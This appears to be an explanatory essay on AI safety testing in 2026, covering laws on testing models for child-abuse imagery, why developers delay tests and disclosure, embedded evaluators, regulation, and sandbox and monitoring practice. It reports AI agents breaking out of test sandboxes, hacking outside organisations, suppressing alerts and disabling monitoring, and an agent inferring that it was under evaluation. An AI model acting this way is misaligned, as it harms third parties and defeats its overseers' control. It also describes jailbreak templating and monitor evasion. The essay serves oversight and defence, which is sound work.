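Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated sexual images of children is a crime in Britain too. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from testing whether their systems could produce such images, or took a serious legal risk if they did. As a result, developers couldn't tell when a safeguard failed or check that a repair had worked.

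The government's answer is a "technology testing defence", which lets the Secretary of State make regulations giving authorised people a defence to specified offences committed during a test. An earlier version of the Crime and Policing Bill covered only sexual abuse images of children. The final version also covers advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence applies throughout the United Kingdom. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister told the House of Lords that testers would work under strict conditions and that breaking them could be an offence.

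The bill became law as the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026, but that didn't make the tests legal. The Act gives ministers the power to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, according to the UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Ministers don't appear to have made any yet. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide from July, notes that only some parts of the Act had come into force. The headline of Greenberg's early news report, *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, was therefore premature. A developer that began testing because of it would still have been at risk.

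The Act could also make one kind of test legally riskier. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a program designed to generate sexual images of children, and this covers anyone who adapts a model for that purpose. Retraining a downloadable model to see how easily its safeguards against such images come off would mean building what the Act prohibits. One available defence is to prove in court that the purpose was to prevent crime, but authorisation in advance would be much safer. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the testing power can permit organisations to possess such programs for this reason. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

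### American proposals

The United States has no equivalent. Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a short, narrow law that protects companies when they test their models for this material. The Department of Justice could act sooner by publishing a letter that promises not to prosecute, as it did for security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could cancel either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but that would be slow and leave most developers unprotected.

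Other bills in Congress address related problems. One promoted by the Office of Senator Cornyn covers screening training data for abuse images, not testing what a finished model can produce. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill that passed the Senate in May 2026. The bill would protect cloud companies that store such material for the police, but it wouldn't protect AI testers.

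Pfefferkorn has found that some people in Congress see a testing exemption as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. Another fear is that offenders would pose as testers to make the images legally. She suggests addressing this by limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. That would be easy to check, but it would leave independent researchers with no legal way to test the company's model.

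## Why would a developer or a government hesitate to go first?

An outside researcher who attacks a safeguard without permission may lose their account or face worse consequences. A developer can attack its own model without anyone's permission, except where the output would be illegal. If it still avoids the most revealing tests, the most likely reason is that the results could harm the developer.

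### What a revealing test can cost

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegation that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The word "knowingly" makes a test result a legal risk, because a company that has recorded a safeguard's failure can no longer claim it didn't know the safeguard was weak.

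Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a paper a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing also comes from the company. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

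The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of that size. Bonta's more serious demands are that OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Bonta is suing over what the agents did to other organisations and what OpenAI told the public about its precautions. He would have had a case without the research papers, so the lawsuit doesn't prove that companies are punished for being honest. But a lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that anything its testers write down may one day appear in a complaint.

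The harm from bad publicity is harder to estimate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes "plummeting approval" of OpenAI's technology after months of security failures. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent company is suing OpenAI. The article is about OpenAI's decision to let more outsiders test its systems. It is hostile because the access fell short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, so a company that had promised nothing would have avoided that headline.

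A bad result can also delay a product. OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and in April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the company feared it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A competitor that hadn't looked for such problems would have had no reason to wait.

Publishing a result may also help attackers. A New York Times reporter watched British government testers get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax at home, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system, according to the version of the article in The Indian Express. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private, usefulness to malicious actors and commercial sensitivity. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies to a particular omission, so a company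 can keep an embarrassing result private and appear responsible.

Finally, the test itself may do harm, which is the central issue in the California case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's complaint about OpenAI's "failure to adequately secure and monitor the testing". A company that ran fewer or easier tests would have been less likely to be responsible for such an attack. The risk is greatest in long, realistic tests of very capable agents, which are also the most likely to reveal something new.

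Individual employees face risks as well. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI told CNBC that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, republished by Formosa Deportiva). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and they may become more careful about whom they talk to even without knowing which side is right.

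### What the developer gets in return

The clearest gain is being able to fix a fault early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then used the failures to build new tests and to improve training and monitoring. OpenAI lost time to the pause, but its customers never encountered those failures.

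Another gain is trust, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists among the purposes of outside assessment, along with finding blind spots. That trust may be worth money in some markets. Raconteur, a British business magazine, advises firms in finance, healthcare and law to assess AI systems with stress tests and red-teaming instead of relying on a supplier's reputation. A supplier that already has good independent results would find those customers easier to win.

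Testing might also help in court, although this is the least certain of the gains. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered the California lawsuit by pointing to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI can use the reports to argue that it took the danger seriously, but Bonta can also use them to argue that the company knew of the danger. They would be a better defence if OpenAI had produced them before the attack.

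The drawbacks also come sooner than the benefits. A delayed release or a hostile headline comes within days and is publicly tied to the company. The benefit of early repair is mostly break-ins that never happen, so no one can count them or give the company credit.

### Waiting for someone else

When a test reveals a flaw, some of the benefit goes to competitors. Suppose several companies hire the same contractor to run their hacking tests, and each suspects that the contractor's sandbox has a leak. If one company investigates and publishes its findings, all of them can fix the problem. But only that company pays for the investigation and gets the bad publicity, so each would prefer that another do it.

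Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. The simplest version has four quantities:

- n is the number of parties that could act.
- b is what every party gains if at least one of them acts.
- c is what acting costs each party that does it. It is smaller than b, so a party would rather act alone than have nobody act.
- q is the probability that a party waits.

A party that acts is certain to get b − c. A party that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so on average it gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)).

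In a symmetric equilibrium, all parties wait with the same probability and none can do better by changing its own behaviour. For that, acting and waiting must be worth the same. If acting were worth more, everyone would act, and then each could save the cost by waiting. If waiting were worth more, everyone would wait, and then each would do better by acting. So

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

which gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). All n parties wait with probability q^n, so

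chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Here are the results for b = 10 and c = 4, which are invented numbers:

| Parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 40% |

Adding companies makes the investigation less likely to happen at all, because each company relies more on the others. The cost, c, matters more than the number of companies, though. If c fell from 4 to 2, the chance that none of five companies investigates would fall from 32% to 13%.

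The model leaves out what a company gains privately by acting. If a company that acts also gets g for itself, in trust or early repairs, c − g replaces c in the formula. With g = 3, the chance that none of the five acts falls to about 6%, and once g reaches c, no company has a reason to wait. Penalizing companies that don't act, or lowering the cost of a test, has the same effect as raising g.

A more serious problem with the model is that one company's test doesn't settle whether another company's system is safe. FAR.AI couldn't tell from its attacks on Grok 4.5 how well Claude Fable 5 would resist them, so it had to run them on Fable 5 as well. If five companies each sell a system, the public needs five tests, and one volunteer leaves four systems untested. The model fits better where companies can use the same knowledge, such as a new testing method, a leak at a common contractor, or a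 kind of misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for.

It also assumes that all parties face the same cost and decide without seeing what the others do. Neither was true in 2026.

### Who spoke first in 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic had disclosed its first three incidents by the end of the month. Meta gave its account in a statement to reporters.

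| | What came before the disclosure | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The victim had already announced the break-in | Company announcement, followed by technical and independent reports |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement | Company report after a search of its own records |
| Meta | The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic | Statement to reporters, with further details from an unnamed source |

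OpenAI was the first developer to speak, but it wasn't a volunteer in the model's sense, because the victim was already investigating and might have identified the attacker. Anthropic had more choice, since neither of the two victims it first reached had noticed anything. It could probably have stayed silent for some time, although that had become riskier once other people were looking for similar cases.

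ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Hugging Face case as the start of a "wave of admissions" about misbehaving models. In one, OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked an Australian government website. According to California, the hack happened in June. The first disclosure seems to have made later ones easier. A second company that admits the same problem stands out less than the first, and it has more to lose if someone else exposes it. The volunteer's dilemma predicts the opposite, because once one party has acted, the others no longer need to.

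All three companies had already run the tests, but disclosure, and even internal investigation, came slowly. Anthropic didn't learn of its January incident until August, and the incident became public only in September. These events are better evidence of reluctance to look closely and speak first than of reluctance to test.

California may have sued only OpenAI because the company disclosed its incidents early, but the difference in scale between those incidents and Anthropic's is an equally good explanation. In September Bonta said his office was examining both companies, according to Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but in November he sued only OpenAI. Pusateri complained that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major lab had identified. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in one attack, while Anthropic found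 six runs in which a model had broken into an outside system, and later a seventh.

### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. A rival that matches a demanding promise so quickly is responding to the private gain g, since neither company wants to look less trustworthy than the other. But the promise was easy to make, and the burden comes when an evaluator starts to read internal documents.

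Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. An evaluator with a partnership to protect faces some of the same harms as the developer when it finds something bad.

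METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, avoids much of this problem. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of three levels. Evaluators on the top two levels can publish without Anthropic's permission, but those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval first.

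OpenAI announced its own programme on the day California sued. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ for each. Apollo has published its terms in some detail, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
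| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
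| Disputed omissions | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

The rule about conversations could matter most. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company advance notice of what its staff have revealed.

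In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

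OpenAI's programme will include some real attempts to defeat safeguards. Apollo will assess whether red-teaming can get models to work covertly against their developers, and METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and may do so again on a larger scale. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. But the first assessments focus on models in training and inside the company, so they won't show much about how easily a malicious customer could jailbreak ChatGPT.

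### Tests that nobody has to be pushed into

Developers and governments have been willing to go first in testing for ordinary jailbreaks. FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish rankings that name the weakest models, and companies pay strangers to report flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute shares the weaknesses it finds with developers, who try to fix them. Davies told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes OpenAI as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

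In each of these cases, testing carries little risk for those who arrange it. FAR.AI doesn't sell a model whose reputation its results could damage. A bug bounty has a budget and a fixed scope, and the company hears about the flaw before the public does. Some published results don't name the products. Raconteur reports that the institute's evaluations covered 22 anonymised models and 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable. Anonymity makes developers more willing to take part, but it also prevents customers from using the results to choose a safer product.

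Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place inside AI companies. That may be adequate for finding and fixing flaws, but outsiders have to trust a company's account of what it found.

### Why governments hold back

The volunteer's dilemma fits governments better than companies, because governments all want to know about the same few models. If Britain finds a way past the safeguards of a new American system, the finding is just as useful in Canada or Japan. Each government could save money by leaving the work to another.

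Britain acted anyway, putting £360 million of public money into its institute. CAISI's budget for 2026 is about $10 million, according to The Indian Express. Seven other countries, including China, France and Japan, now have similar bodies, so moving early seems to have encouraged others to follow rather than wait. This may be partly because a government gains privately from doing its own tests. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing. It shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so a country that waits for others may never see the most sensitive findings.

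The institute has no regulatory power, however, and it doesn't learn how the leading models are trained. Companies can refuse it access to their unreleased models, which gives it a reason to be tactful about what it publishes. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected to the lack of common standards between the British and American bodies. Their objection is fair, since two institutes with different methods could give the same model different results, but a government that waited for agreed standards would test nothing for years.

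A government that finds a serious flaw but cannot stop the release is also in an awkward position, because people will later ask what it knew. Its tests can themselves cause harm, as the British institute learned when agents in its July tests acted against real people and organisations.

In the United States, the main obstacle is economic. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and, according to CNBC, is unwilling to slow an industry that is driving growth and the stock market. A country may fear that its companies will fall behind if it imposes demanding tests before others do.

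### Rules that make everyone go at once

A rule that makes every company test on the same schedule can remove much of the penalty for going first. A company that publishes a weakness stands out less when its competitors have to publish theirs in the same month. But the rule helps only if it requires someone to attack the safeguards. An auditor who only checks that a company has a red-teaming policy and that managers have signed the forms could approve a system that a skilled attacker would break quickly.

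| Measure | Who has to act | Does it require attempts to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that chose to sign | Not explicitly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers it covers, through annual audits from 2028 | Only if the audit standard includes them |
| California's auditor registry | Auditors | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, though the developer can run the tests |

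Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company commits to an independent check of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The best way to check this would be to try to bypass the safeguards, but a company could also claim to have met its commitment by reviewing documents. The signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

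The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to define what counts as an adequate attack. If they don't define it, the most thorough company will again take on burdens that the others avoid.

Under Illinois' SB 315, annual audits begin in 2028. A fixed yearly date is useful because no company has to decide whether to go first, and investors and journalists would come to expect some bad findings. If the auditors compare a company's conduct with its own published framework, the company with the vaguest framework will pass most easily. The audits would be more informative if the auditors hired a red team and reported how many hours it spent. Two years is also a long wait, since an audit in 2028 will cover models that don't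 yet exist.

California's registry, a public list of qualified auditors, could help people decide whom to trust by making it harder for a developer to hire a friendly firm with no relevant skill. It would be more useful if, to register, auditors had to show they could break safeguards and disclose any other business with the developers. But a registry alone doesn't oblige a company to hire anyone on the list.

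The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the tests themselves. Developers of general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk must conduct and document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, such a fine could easily exceed the cost of running a test, and in the volunteer's dilemma nobody has a reason to wait when the penalty for waiting is larger than the cost of acting.

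A developer that is required to test can still choose a weak test. It could give inexperienced attackers two days, find nothing, and document the result in full. Because a bad finding would still hurt the company, the requirement would only lead it to test weakly instead of not testing. To prevent this, the Commission would have to set a minimum for the attackers' skill and time, or use its power to run its own tests often enough that a developer with a weak test would run a real risk of being exposed.

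Amodei has proposed a stricter arrangement for the United States. Anthropic had supported transparency bills in several states, including SB 315, but in June 2026 he argued that transparency was no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He calls for compulsory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether an aircraft may fly.

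Anthropic might benefit from such a law, because it can afford the tests and a smaller competitor might not be able to. But a third party would test every model before release, so a developer couldn't protect its launch date by skipping the tests. The other measures mostly lack this advantage.

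## How can these tests be run safely?

After Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both were running again by 31 August 2026. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

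OpenAI and AISI also changed their procedures. Most of the evidence for the new rules comes from that summer's failures, not from experiments comparing safer tests with riskier ones. AISI is part of the British government, so its advice is official guidance. A company's own rules are weaker support because the company can change them at any time. A few of the protections below are supported only by common sense.

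### Before the run

Testers need written permission from everyone whose systems they will use, including contractors and cloud providers. The permission should list who may do what, until when, and which safeguards will be off. This prevents misunderstandings like the one Anthropic had with its partner about internet access. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, official guidance from AISI, covers part of this process. It describes a protocol in which the technical leads and a senior person responsible for the evaluation decide case by case how much isolation it needs. They consider the tools the model can use, the machine it runs on and the network it can reach.

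The list of disabled safeguards should include an end date for each. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic is now building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than they should have.

The agent needs a written scope as well. Anthropic wants every prompt to name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, and to state the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false, and a model that discovers this may start to doubt that anything around it is real. The evidence for a clear scope is fairly good, since explicit instructions made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra. AISI hadn't told its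 agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were out of scope, so instructions can't replace a technical limit.

Stand-ins are harmless substitutes for dangerous requests or targets. A simulated company is a good substitute for a real one if nobody owns its name. Irregular's engineers usually checked this but still missed a small website. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as .test, that nobody can register, but an agent would know from such a name that it was in a test. Although it isn't established practice, it would be sensible for testers to register an ordinary-looking name themselves, so that an agent that got out would reach only their own site.

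Harmless requests are less satisfactory. A filter trained to recognise questions about a dangerous bacterium may ignore a similar question about baker's yeast, and the tester would then report a failure that doesn't exist. A filter that blocks the whole subject would cause the opposite mistake. Timm and colleagues therefore used harmful requests, but they tried to make the malicious purpose unmistakable rather than the harm as great as possible. They point out that extreme requests may be easier for safeguards to detect. In the example they published from their more technical set, they replaced the names of the organisms with blanks. Their approach keeps the test realistic while avoiding the worst material, although the answers can still be dangerous.

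Someone then has to check that the sandbox is closed, as Anthropic requires before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The incidents at Irregular are direct evidence that this check is needed. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It makes sense for someone other than the sandbox's builder to do the check, because a builder who wrongly believes a connection is closed may misread the settings again.

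Checking a sandbox's settings won't reveal a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from in July. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses, first by analysing the settings and then by trying to escape. People supervise the model closely and tell it to stop and report if it escapes. It has no internet access during this exercise, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Testers should also start the real evaluation with a fresh copy of the model that has no notes from the exercise, because those notes might show it how to escape.

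A dry run with a weak model is a cheap way to find missing files, broken tasks and monitors that record nothing. The case for using a weak model rests only on common sense, but AISI and Anthropic both now check that tasks are solvable, and AISI requires the intended route to work. A weak model may not be able to complete a hard task, so a person should also follow the intended route. A successful dry run is almost no evidence of containment, because a stronger model may find a way out that the weak one missed.

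### During the run

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all now restrict network access, which makes this the most widely supported rule. Anthropic allows no access by default. AISI requires testers to justify access, and is building finer network controls into its simulated networks. OpenAI bars its high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It puts one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the larger system, so that a single flaw shouldn't let an agent out.

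However, a closed sandbox can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that researchers put in a sandbox and told to find out where it was. At first it could reach only language models, through an internal relay. It identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. It also concluded that it was in an evaluation.

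OpenClaw had instructions to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with another task would do so. Removing more clues may not help, because an empty environment is also a clue. Realistic simulated websites would probably work better. If an agent still sometimes recognizes the test, a clean result is less convincing, but that does less harm than an attack on strangers. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

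Testers should also remove safeguards one at a time. In the summer's tests, several were missing at once. To measure hacking ability, testers have to turn off a filter that blocks hacking, but they can leave on a monitor that looks only for escapes. Anthropic has built one that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

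The main argument for removing safeguards in stages is that if testers remove four at once and the agent fails, they don't know which one mattered. Removing each in turn takes five sets of runs, including one with all four on. This can miss overlap between safeguards. If two filters catch the same attack, removing either one changes nothing, and each will look unnecessary. Testing every combination would reveal the overlap but would take 16 sets of runs.

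The evidence for live monitoring is strong. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) notes that the earliest incident the company had reported by then went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

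Monitoring can also interfere with what it measures. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified its escape monitor for training to reduce this incentive. The problem is smaller in an evaluation, because the model does not learn from being caught. But if testers end a run at the first violation, they cannot see how far the model would have gone.

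Some evidence supports limiting the time and the number of agents, though neither company's rules nor AISI's set a figure. OpenAI's agents joined the message board more often when they could reason for longer. The company had deliberately allowed this to measure the most its models could do, and a tight limit would have defeated that aim. A reasonable compromise is to start with short runs and lengthen them only after the short ones stay within scope. The number of agents matters because they can share what they find. In both the OpenAI and AISI cases, agents used things that others had left behind, so a limit on their number should come with separate storage for each agent.

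Finally, one named person needs the authority to stop everything. Axios reported that OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the June alert, and the company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

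That could give an agent an hour. The agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, so a one-hour limit would probably have prevented most of that damage, but it may be too long for a faster agent. The rule also has to work in practice, and in September another OpenAI run continued long after an alert. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds. That seems the right default, because a needless stop wastes some computing time while a late one can harm people outside the company.

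### After the run

After each test, testers should wipe the working environment but keep the logs somewhere that no agent can reach. Wiping the environment prevents agents in the next test from using what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. Keeping the logs lets testers find incidents later, as Anthropic did by reading old transcripts. When OpenAI found files that its agents had placed on a public service, it preserved copies before removing them.

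Harmful text needs more restrictive storage than ordinary logs. A successful jailbreak produces an answer that the safeguards were supposed to prevent, and leaking it would defeat the purpose of the test. It makes sense to encrypt these answers, limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them. The grader's verdict and a short description are enough for most later work, but once an answer is deleted, nobody can check whether the grader was right.

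Common sense also supports looking after testers. Five people at FAR.AI produced 720 labels for jailbreak attempts. Most technical answers about chemistry are unlikely to upset anyone, but graphic violence or sexual abuse can, particularly after weeks of it. Employers can let people decline certain subjects, rotate the work, use automated graders so people see less of this material, and pay for counselling. These measures are inexpensive, although having fewer people read the answers may lead to more grading errors.

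Next, the tester tells the developer privately, so that it can repair the weakness before attackers hear of it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two government bodies with materially improving the security of its systems. Anthropic is describing its own partners, but it had no obvious need to admit that its systems required improvement. Anyone else affected by a test needs to know too. Before publishing its account of one test, AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform its agents had used, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there and inform the users they had contacted.

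A private report is little use without a retest. In July OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service its agents had exploited, but agents were online again about two days later. A retest of a jailbreak also has to use different wording. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies block the widely shared ones, while the underlying method still works in a new form. They recommend turning each jailbreak into a reusable template so later tests can try many versions.

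### Publishing without giving instructions

FAR.AI published its overall results but removed details that might help an attacker. It labelled some attack components only by number in its charts and left out the jailbreaks that produced its sample conversations. Before publication, it sent companies an unredacted version so that they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can still request that version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

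This arrangement lets qualified people check the work, which neither full secrecy nor ordinary redaction allows. But FAR.AI decides who counts as an "established" researcher, and a graduate student might not. Readers who can't get the full version also have to trust that the attacks were as varied as FAR.AI describes. An independent reader could reduce the need for that trust by repeating a random sample of the attacks and publishing only the success rate.

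Publishing a method is safer after companies have repaired the flaw it exploits, but some risk remains because the same method may work on another company's model. A tester can leave out the method and still publish much of what matters, including the number of attempts, the attackers' skill, the safeguards that were on and the definition of failure.

After something goes wrong, outside reviewers can examine records that the public can't see, but they may miss relevant events if the scope of their review is too narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June. It would be better if the reviewers could choose the dates.

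### What software testing can and can't teach

Many of these protections come from older kinds of testing. In authorised penetration testing, a company hires people to break into its computers under a written agreement that names the systems, the dates and an emergency contact. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure, for example by switching off a server, to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. They start with a small part of the system and decide beforehand what would make them stop the test. OpenAI is adopting similar methods, with automated attacks that regularly check whether its controls still work and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

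The comparison with penetration testing fails because a human tester understands the agreement and can lose a job or go to prison for breaking it. An AI agent faces no such penalty, and it may misread the limits of the test or rationalize exceeding them. The people running the test therefore need protection from the agent's actions as well as from mistakes in the agreement.

Fault injection is a poor comparison for these tests because a server that engineers have switched off stays off, while an agent that meets a barrier may look for another way through. Starting small is still sensible, but a hundred uneventful runs with one agent don't show what a thousand agents will do if they can exchange messages.

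### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its agent obeys a ban on contacting outside systems, and hopes to claim that the agent breaks it in fewer than 1% of runs. The plan and its numbers are invented, but they follow the practices above where possible.

The testers ask the agent to repair a small accounting program. They tell it to work only in one folder, contact no other system, and stop and explain if it can't finish. A file it needs is missing, but a simulated code-sharing site outside the permitted area has a copy. The site runs inside the sandbox, which has no route to the real internet. The testers write 100 versions of the task and run each three times.

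These tasks deliberately break the rule that tasks should be solvable, as tests of restraint often do. The agent can't reach anything real, and it can succeed by reporting the problem. The testers also run 50 tasks in which the file is present, because otherwise an agent that gave up on everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic had no warning of the July incidents from its earlier checks, and has since added a similar test before releasing its models, a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution.

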